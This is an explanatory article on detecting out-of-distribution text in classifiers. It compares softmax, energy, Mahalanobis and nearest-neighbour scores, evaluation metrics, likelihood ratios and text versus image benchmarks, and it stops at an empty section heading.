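# Representation Learning for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Text, and How Unified Frameworks Compare with Earlier Methods

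## How a text classifier can recognise inputs unlike its training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, and OOD detection is meant to stop it from giving meaningless answers. A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the training data, and OOD if it comes from another source or belongs to a class absent from training.

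Suppose a bank's developers label customers' requests with one of 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card or asking about an exchange rate, and train a chat assistant's classifier on them. If a customer then asks how long to roast a chicken, no intent fits. But an ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the 77 intents for any text, so one intent always ranks highest, and the assistant may reply with instructions for blocking a card. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) illustrate the same failure with a personal-finance assistant in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They consider such requests inevitable because most users do not know exactly which functions a system supports. They also consider it worse to accept an unsupported request than to reject a supported one, because a needless fallback reply at least prompts the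 user to try again.

The classifier has two jobs: to sort the texts that fit its known classes and to reject the rest. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. The known classes are numbered 1 to K, everything else forms class K+1, and the goal is to find the predictor with the lowest error rate over all K+1 classes. Training data usually contain no example of class K+1, and no sample could cover everything in it. Systems therefore commonly compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score S(x) for each text x and compare it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the text and outputs one of the K classes; otherwise it rejects the text. Developers typically set λ so that about 95% of in-distribution texts pass, which requires no OOD text.

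### From a text to class probabilities

S(x) is computed entirely from the network's internal representation of the text, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The neural network that produces this representation is called an encoder. Most encoders in this field are Transformers, and the best-known is BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained the model on unlabelled text by training it to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They then adapted it to particular tasks by adding a single output layer.

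BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker called CLS in front of them. Each layer of the network recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, so by the last layer the marker's vector can hold information from the whole text. The output layer normally receives only this CLS vector. *MaxPoolBERT*, a 2025 paper on improving the CLS vector, describes it as having to carry all the necessary information from the input. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a review of fast decision models, notes that the CLS vector discards useful information held in other tokens and intermediate layers.

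Write h for the representation. The output layer computes one number per class, the logit $f_j = \mathbf{w}_j^\top h + b_j$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i}}$$

Fine-tuning means training the encoder's weights further, together with the new output layer, on the labelled ID texts. A frozen encoder keeps its pre-trained weights. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, the average over N training texts of the negative log-probability of the right class:

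$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A text whose right class gets probability 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6. Training lowers the loss by raising the right logit relative to the others. No term in the formula rewards the encoder for keeping a property of the text that does not help to tell the K classes apart. Pre-training may have put a great deal about topic, style and length into h, and fine-tuning is free to keep it or to erase it. (This is the motive for methods that train on the joint probability p(x,y), so that the representation has to account for the text as well as its label.)

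Pre-training can also make it unclear which distribution "OOD" refers to. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines ID by the classifier's own task data, regardless of what was in the encoder's pre-training data. BERT's pre-training data probably included thousands of recipes, but the roast chicken recipe is still OOD for the bank's classifier because recipes are not part of its task data.

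### Five scores

Five scores recur in the research, two that use the class outputs and three that use the representation directly. In each formula below, a higher value means a more ID-like text.

The oldest of the five is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

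$$S_{MSP}(x) = \max_j \; p(y=j \mid x)$$

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" found that the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class tends to be lower for OOD inputs. However, this probability is a poor measure of confidence. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average probability of 91%. The paper attributes this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

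The energy score also starts from the logits but skips the division. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$ (leaving out an adjustable temperature) and score it by the negative:

$$S_{energy}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score are closely related, since $\log S_{MSP} = f_{max} - S_{energy}$. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. The energy score therefore retains the overall size of the logits, which can help separate ID from OOD inputs. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an ID image and an OOD image had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which no practical threshold would separate, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score is still used, with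 modifications. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes get larger logits than others on ID data regardless of the evidence in a particular input.

The Mahalanobis score works on h itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how widely representations spread around their class means in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

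$$S_{Maha}(x) = -\min_c \, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID texts vary little. For this to be a good measure, each class should form a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and all the clouds should have the same shape.

Cosine similarity needs no such clouds. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, take the smallest angle between h and the representation $h_i$ of any text in a set of ID examples kept aside for validation:

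$$S_{cos}(x) = \max_i \, \cos(h, h_i)$$

The k-nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scales every representation to length 1, giving $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{kNN}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so with k = 1 and the same reference examples this score ranks texts exactly as cosine similarity does. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example that lies near an OOD input. Sun and colleagues had reason to avoid the Gaussian assumption, since a statistical test on their image classifier's features rejected it for every class. Their method requires storing a vector for each training example, while the Mahalanobis score needs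 only the class means and one matrix.

The signs in these formulas are worth checking before copying them, because both papers print the Mahalanobis score with a sign that contradicts their own convention. Zhou and colleagues define a higher score as more OOD, but their minus sign makes the score higher for ID texts. Uppaal and colleagues use the opposite convention, which requires the minus sign, but leave it out.

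### Measuring a detector

A good score ranks in-distribution (ID) texts above out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID text scores higher. Suppose three ID texts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD texts score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30. The ID text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

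AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID texts accepted against the share of OOD texts accepted as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random ID text scores higher than a random OOD text, so it doesn't depend on choosing a particular threshold. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

A deployed system needs a threshold, and FAR95 is the share of OOD texts accepted when λ is lowered just enough to accept 95% of ID texts. With only three ID texts, all three must be accepted, so λ drops to 0.60. One of the three OOD texts, with a score of 0.80, is then accepted too, so FAR95 is 33%. Some papers call the same quantity FPR95 or FAR@95. However, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses FAR95 to mean the share of ID texts wrongly rejected when the detector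 catches 95% of OOD texts, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of other papers.

AUROC and FAR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Over six collections of OOD images, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax probability with energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but cut the average FAR95 from 51% to 33%. AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD examples, whereas FAR95 depends heavily on the scores of the lowest-scoring ID examples.

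Neither figure reflects how rare OOD texts are. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 daily requests are OOD and the detector has a respectable FAR95 of 10%. It stops 45 of the 50, but also 5% of the 950 legitimate requests, or about 48. More than half of the fallback replies therefore go to customers the assistant could have helped.

### What no score can recover

A two-dimensional representation is enough to show how the scores differ and what they have in common. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and shared covariance diag(1, 0.25), so the standard deviation within each class is 1 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second.

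Lee and colleagues based their score on a link between such clouds and the softmax classifier. Up to a constant, the log-density of class c at the point h is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \; + \; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of two classes. The remaining terms are linear in h and give exactly a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. But the cancelled term is the one that grows as h moves away from the centre of the data. In the example, the weights are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a bias of −2 for both classes, so the second feature has no effect on the logits. Four points score as follows.

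| Point | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean | The same distance without the second feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 36 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −1.31 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 0) | 1.0000 | 10.00 | 16 | 16 |

The point (2, 3) has logits of 2 and −6. Their difference of 8 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997, the same as for a text at the centre of the class. The point's squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/0.25 = 36, and about 1.5 in a hundred million members of the class lie at least that far out. A detector using either output score would accept the point, but one using the Mahalanobis score would reject it.

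The point (0, 0) shows the opposite error. It lies midway between the classes, so its softmax probability is as low as possible, yet it is an ordinary text, since about 14% of each class lies at least that far from the class mean. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this a confusion between uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about whether the input is ID. When they tested photographs to which several labels could apply, output scores separated these normal ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The energy score also errs, giving the best score of the four points to (6, 0), which lies well outside both clouds.

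Distance scores can detect the strange text only if the representation keeps the second feature. If training removes that feature, the logits and the cross-entropy loss do not change, because its weight was zero. But (2, 3) and (2, 0) both become the single number 2, so the strange text's squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 36 to 0, its cosine similarity becomes 1, and its nearest-neighbour distance becomes 0. Any score that depends only on the representation must give the same value to two texts with the same representation, so no such score can distinguish these two.

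*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits any feature vector into a part that affects the logits and a part in the null space, which the output layer maps to zero. If a representation of 768 numbers, the size in the standard BERT model, feeds a layer with 77 classes, at least 691 independent directions have no effect on the logits. An OOD text can differ from ID texts along these directions without changing any class probability. The softmax step also discards the overall size of the logits.

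Real networks seldom erase a feature as cleanly as in the example, so how close they come to this limit has to be measured. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The classifier can tell its three classes apart without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. They also estimated the limit itself by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, information that a real detector never has. This classifier still made errors on difficult OOD images, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. That is somewhat too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

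Their broader conclusion, that a classifier trained only on ID classes is unsuited to detecting OOD inputs, is most convincing when the classifier learns its features only from the labels. A text encoder already has features from pre-training. Even so, pre-training does not remove the limit in images. With a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% of this error remained on the hardest comparison.

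### Kinds of unfamiliar text, and two ways to test for them

Whether a missing feature does harm depends on how the unfamiliar text differs from the training data. Arora and colleagues split a representation into semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label, and background features, whose distribution is the same for every label. Background features therefore cancel out of the class probabilities. In the two-feature example, the first feature is semantic and the second, which cancelled out, is background.

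In semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was absent from training. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. In background shift, the classes stay the same but the source, style or length of the text changes. This happens when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, which express praise in similar ways but say "book" instead of "movie". Image researchers usually call this covariate shift, as does *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey that brings together five related problems.

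The roast chicken query is an example of semantic shift because no intent covers it, but it also changes the subject. All 77 intents concern banking, so the subject doesn't help distinguish between them and counts as a background feature. A new class can therefore stand out mainly through features that were background in the training data. A request for a banking service that no intent covers may not stand out this way, because it uses the usual vocabulary. The detector then has to rely on finer differences.

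Test designs follow the same divide. In a cross-task test, the ID and OOD texts come from datasets made for different tasks, so both kinds of shift occur together. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and used English sentences from machine-translation datasets as OOD texts. A same-domain test holds out some classes of a single dataset and uses their texts as the OOD texts. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024) describes a test of this kind that suits the banking assistant, called BANKING77-OOS. It divides a dataset of banking requests with 77 intents into 50 known classes and 27 held-out classes that resemble them in meaning. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) argue that evaluations had neglected such requests, which are inside the domain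 but outside the supported intents.

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of score. Zhou and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on 20 subjects. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 98.3% when the OOD texts came from other tasks, but 77.2% when they came from a subject held out of training. Arora and colleagues consider the easier test less realistic and leave it out of their study, arguing that people usually know what a system is for and seldom send it inputs meant for another task. A bank's system may occasionally get a request for a chicken recipe, but it will probably get many more questions about banking services it doesn't support.

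Results also depend on which differences should count as OOD. Li and colleagues give one example from language, a model trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The output scores performed very poorly with SNLI as the OOD dataset, with a FAR95 above 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its sentence pairs is a mistake only if the aim was to detect a change of source. Their second OOD dataset, QNLI, better supports their case because it pairs questions with sentences and has different labels, and FAR95 still exceeded 92%.

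### Rejecting errors, and adapting to new text

Selective prediction also withholds some answers, but it aims to avoid mistakes whatever their cause. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections. Success is also measured differently. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) wanted a question-answering system to answer as many questions as possible at a set accuracy. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, their method answered 56% at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when the system relied on its own probabilities.

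Selective predictors and OOD detectors should both reject a text from an unknown class, because every available answer is wrong. They should behave differently when a customer writes an ambiguous but ordinary banking request and the classifier picks the wrong intent. A selective predictor should reject that request, while an OOD detector should accept it. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the two problems separate from the start, even though they used one score for both. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats OOD detection as a weak form of selective prediction and recommends rejecting likely errors directly when the goal is reliable predictions. That is sound advice if only accuracy matters, but it is less useful to a developer who also wants to find out which new intents customers are asking for, a use that Larson and colleagues mention.

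Domain adaptation, by contrast, aims to classify the unfamiliar text correctly. It assumes that the set of labels stays the same and, as Lang and colleagues describe it, uses some unlabelled text from the new source during training. It can therefore address background shift but not new classes. Sometimes adaptation is unnecessary. A classifier that Arora and colleagues fine-tuned on short film reviews was right about 94.4% of business reviews, compared with 93.8% of film reviews, so a detector that rejected the business reviews would mostly have discarded correct answers.

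## Methods borrowed from image recognition, and why text fell behind (2017 to 2020)

Most of the OOD scores now used on text come from research on image classifiers. The oldest, the softmax baseline, is a partial exception because the paper in which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it covered images, speech and text. That paper appeared at a conference in 2017 and is also the source of the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

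Its text classifiers were very simple. One averaged the vectors of a review's words and passed the average to a linear layer. After training on IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, its softmax probabilities separated those reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, and from professional critics' snippets with 94%. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, also reached 95% against photographs of scenes. When the unfamiliar text came from subjects left out of training, the AUROC was 92% and 95% on two collections of Reuters news stories, but 75% on 20 Newsgroups. A network trained to label the part of speech of each word in a newspaper separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but from words in weblogs with only 61%, the worst result, because weblogs are closer to newspapers in style.

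In 2017, out-of-distribution detection for text was hardly behind detection for images. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well", but the method that soon outperformed theirs on images was introduced with experiments on images alone.

### Mahalanobis distance and its additions

Lee and colleagues called their 2018 framework unified because one score detects both OOD images and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. The framework adds two steps to the Mahalanobis score. It computes the score at every layer of the network and takes a weighted average, and it adds a little noise to each input before scoring it. If M(x) is the score of image x, the altered image is

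$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$$

so each pixel moves a small distance ε in whichever direction raises the score. Lee and colleagues measured what each step contributed when a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Score | AUROC | FAR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
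| Mahalanobis with input noise | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis over all layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The distance score by itself accounts for only about a third of the fall in FAR95. Averaging over layers works for any deep network, but the noise step doesn't work on words because it needs small changes to the input, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, and a word can only be swapped for a different word, such as "cash" for "card".

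In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried a workaround on DNA, which, like text, is a sequence of discrete symbols. They adapted ODIN, an earlier image method that also perturbs its inputs, by perturbing the numbers entering the network's last layer instead. The adapted method separated known from newly discovered bacteria with an AUROC of 70%, compared with 63% for the softmax baseline. The Mahalanobis score reached only 53%, close to guessing, although it had reached 94% in the same paper's image experiment. Ren and colleagues suggest that the new bacteria were too closely related to the known ones. A result from one small network on DNA is limited evidence about Transformers, but it was an early sign that the distance score's lead on images might not carry over.

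### Training on borrowed outliers

Lee and colleagues' method leaves the classifier as it is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. They collected texts or images from some unrelated source and taught the classifier to be undecided about them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(j \mid x')\Big]$$

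The first term is the usual cross-entropy on ID examples. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With two classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 contributes 2.31, while one that gets 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.69. The weight λ was 1 in the text experiments.

The study also tested text, using sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers and test texts from ten other sources. Average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% on 20 Newsgroups, from 82.1% to 99.3% on TREC (questions sorted into 50 types) and from 61.6% to 89.3% on SST (sentences from film reviews). These gains are large, but they all come from cross-task tests, because Hendrycks and colleagues held out no classes of text. They did run comparable tests on images, with uneven results. For a classifier of 365 types of scene, outlier exposure raised the AUROC against 69 further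 types only from 61.5% to 63.1%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on the different classes of CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. A bank that mostly expects unsupported banking requests could not have predicted from these results whether its own gain would be small or large.

Zhan, Liu and Wu later objected in *VI-OOD* (2024) that no chosen dataset can represent the huge space of real OOD texts. The outliers apparently don't have to, since replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg gave almost the same average on SST, 90.1%. But they do have to resemble the ID texts to some extent. When Hendrycks and colleagues skipped the preprocessing that made Wikipedia sentences look more like the training texts, detection was significantly worse, probably because the network could learn some superficial cue instead.

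### Likelihood, and why it failed on images

A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of the input itself, without labels. A language model, for example, computes it by multiplying together the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Rejecting inputs with low p(x) looks like a direct way to catch differences that cross-entropy training may discard.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution images can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image generator that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. It needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for photos of house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Two other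 types of generative model behaved the same way. Reversing the score wouldn't help in general, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gave them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

In a Gaussian distribution with thousands of dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies far from it. A bland input near the centre can therefore have a higher density than any ordinary sample. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise trace the effect partly to the means and variances of the two image collections.

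*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This method failed for a Glow model trained on photographs of faces, because CIFAR images had likelihoods closer to the expected value than new faces did.

Ren and colleagues had a different explanation. They split an input into a background part and a semantic part, and argued that the background dominates the likelihood. In one image experiment, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. Their remedy was to train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data, typically with 10% to 20% of the symbols replaced at random, so that it learns only the background. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods:

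$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels out of the ratio. The ratio raised AUROC from 9.5% to 93% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 63% to 76% for the bacteria. It should be poor at detecting background shift, because it removes the features that change.

Ren and colleagues mentioned text as an example, with common function words as the background, but didn't test it. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) tested ratios on text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They created a dataset, ROSTD, by having annotators write about 4,600 sentences that fit none of the intents in an existing dataset of requests to a digital assistant. They also held out intents from SNIPS, a smaller dataset. For the background model, they replaced half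 the words at random, in three versions that differed in how often they drew rare words. The table gives AUROC, using the best of the three versions for each ratio, which slightly overstates how well the ratios perform.

| Score | ROSTD (newly written sentences) | SNIPS (held-out intents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| Distance of class probabilities from class frequencies | 95.8% | 94.5% |
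| Language-model likelihood | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Generative-classifier likelihood | 97.4% | 85.2% |
| Generative-classifier likelihood ratio | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Plain likelihood worked on ROSTD. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen something similar. A word-level language model trained on newspaper text distinguished that text from web text with an AUROC of 81%, while an image model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 16% against images of house numbers. Neither text experiment reproduced the sharp reversal seen with images.

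The ratio was not a reliable fix either. On ROSTD, two of the three noise types lowered the language model's AUROC, to 94.7% and 93.6%, although Gangal and colleagues write that ratios always beat plain likelihood. The other summary measures improved with those two noise types, except for the false-alarm rate. On SNIPS, the ratio helped a great deal. A plausible reason is that held-out SNIPS intents share most of their wording with the known ones, so common words obscure the difference, whereas the ROSTD sentences already use different words.

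The second row of the table uses the same kind of classifier as the first, but scores each input by how far its class probabilities are from the class frequencies in training. When an input gave the classifier little evidence for any class, its predictions were apparently close to those frequencies, which are very unequal in ROSTD. Much of the softmax baseline's poor performance therefore came from the choice of score rather than from missing information.

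The generative classifier estimates p(x|y)p(y), which is the joint probability p(x,y). Zhan and colleagues returned to that objective five years later with a Transformer.

### How far text really lagged

Zhan and colleagues describe OOD detection in text as neglected and cite only three earlier studies that focus on it. A year before, Lang and colleagues had published a survey covering dozens of methods. They group the methods by the available training data, which may include OOD examples, consist only of labelled ID texts, or have no labels. In the earliest text study they list, from 2016, Fei and Liu trained a classifier with an extra class for everything unknown.

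The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as OOD research on text. Dialogue researchers studied "out-of-scope" requests, "out-of-domain" sentences and "unknown intents", which Zhan and colleagues treat as a limited special case. This work is narrower because it deals with short requests, but a banking assistant that rejects unsupported requests is doing exactly the task defined at the start. Image research was larger, and it had a broad survey two years before Lang and colleagues published what they call the first review to focus on language. Still, text research is better described as smaller and scattered under several names than as neglected.

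Text fell behind partly because small edits can change its meaning. Image researchers routinely mirror and crop their training pictures, since a mirrored cat is still a cat, but cropping the first word of "don't cancel my card" reverses the request. Creating varied examples of a known class is therefore riskier with text, though still possible. Lang and colleagues describe contrastive training that pairs a text with its back-translation, a version translated into another language and back. When creating pseudo-outliers, researchers want the meaning to change.

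Reconstruction is a more limited obstacle, because the difficulty is specific to methods that compress a text into one vector and then rebuild it. Hendrycks and Gimpel had improved their baseline on speech and handwritten digits with a network that reconstructs the input from the classifier's representation, but they did not try it on text. Zhan and colleagues explain that text is less suited to this because pixels carry an image's content directly, while tokens are only entries from a fixed dictionary, without their context. But language models learn by predicting tokens, and Gangal and colleagues got good results with token prediction.

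Text labels are also said to be scarce and subjective, and subjectivity is the more serious problem. Yelp's restaurant and business reviews provide nearly 600,000 labelled texts, ten times the number of images in CIFAR-10. But text classes can be hard to separate. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) used news headlines in 42 classes, which they had to merge into 17 because some were so similar. Even then, their classifier correctly classified only 82% of headlines from the seven largest classes. If a held-out class overlaps with a known one, accepting one of its texts as in-distribution may not be a mistake, and the AUROC will understate the detector's performance.

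### Benchmarks for images and for text

The best-supported reason text fell behind is the lack of an agreed benchmark, if that includes informal agreement on which datasets to use. Between 2017 and 2020, image researchers habitually used the same pairs of datasets. Lee, Nalisnick and Ren and their colleagues all tested CIFAR-10 against house numbers, so a reader can set their results side by side. The text studies of the period used different datasets and different ideas of what should count as OOD. Text researchers began to share datasets from 2020, when Hendrycks and others assembled a group of cross-task datasets that Zhou and colleagues extended and Zhan and colleagues reused. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put over 30 methods into one codebase with a common set of tests, but it came too late to explain the earlier lead in image research. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) described the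 first version as limited in scale and scope, and added tests that combine detecting new classes with recognising known ones under changed conditions.

Baran and colleagues made the closest attempt at a text equivalent. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and applied eight methods from image research, keeping the settings recommended in the original papers. Their experiment is also a fair test of the complaint that researchers applied image methods to text unchanged. The table shows AUROC for six of the eight methods. Each value in the first two numeric columns is an average over six pairs of datasets.

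| Method | New subject area | Same task, new source | Held-out news classes | Scrambled headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 93% | 82% | 74% | 59% |
| Energy | 96% | 81% | 78% | 60% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 97% | 92% | 80% | 68% |
| ViM | 98% | 91% | 80% | 61% |
| KL-Matching | 78% | 50% | 63% | 51% |
| DICE | 53% | 48% | 58% | 51% |

Some image methods work on text without modification. The nearest-neighbour score beat the softmax baseline in every test, and ViM, which combines the representation with the logits, did so in most. DICE, which switches off part of the output layer's weights, and KL-Matching, which compares class probabilities with the average for each class, were often no better than guessing. Baran and colleagues did no tuning, so settings chosen for images may explain those failures, which would support the complaint about unadapted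 methods.

The energy score was better than softmax probability when the subject changed, but not when only the source of the reviews changed. The task in the first column is also easier than its label in the paper, "semantic shift", suggests. A classifier of computing discussions had to reject posts about sport or politics, so the vocabulary changed along with the class. When the new classes came from the same news site, no method exceeded 80%. Fake headlines made of random words from headlines in the same class were even harder to detect, although a person would spot them at once. The fine-tuned classifier evidently relied mostly on which words occurred.

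With one encoder and eight methods, this benchmark is much smaller than OpenOOD, and no text benchmark of comparable standing appears to have replaced it by 2026. The gap between text and images has narrowed more in methods than in benchmarks. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector designed specifically for language models, which learns how to combine the vectors of individual tokens instead of averaging them. It cut FAR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% for a system that summarises news articles, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for one that translates English into French.

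## Fine-tuned Transformers, distance scores and contrastive training (2020 to 2021)

Pre-trained Transformers improved OOD detection on text before anyone had designed a detector for them. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained eleven classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and used the maximum softmax probability as the OOD score for each. The OOD texts were discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups, English sentences from two translation datasets (WMT16 and Multi30K), and sentence pairs from two logical inference datasets (RTE and SNLI). Most of the older classifiers started from ready-made word vectors (word2vec and GloVe). Some combined these vectors with a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, and others with an LSTM, which reads a text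 word by word.

The table shows averages over the five sources. The false-alarm rate is FAR95 as Arora and colleagues define it, the share of ID texts that the detector flags as OOD when it flags 95% of OOD texts.

| Classifier | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 54.2% | 88.4% | 80.6% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 60.4% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
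| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
| BERT-base | 88.1% | 33.0% | 91.9% |
| BERT-large | 88.4% | 30.5% | 93.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.7% | 43.0% | 95.6% |

One of the LSTMs did no better than chance. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17% on 20 Newsgroups, so it usually assigned higher confidence to posts on subjects like motorcycles and computer hardware than to film reviews.

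It is less clear why the Transformers did so well. Higher accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the LSTMs were more accurate than the convolutional network but worse at detection. The amount of pre-training text can't be the whole reason either, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on roughly 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse pre-training text and self-supervised training (such as predicting hidden words) each explain part of the gain, but they did not test the two separately. Their detection results give only mixed support to the diversity explanation. RoBERTa was pre-trained on a larger and more varied set of text than BERT, yet its AUROC was about the same and its false-alarm rate was higher.

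### Distance scores on fine-tuned encoders

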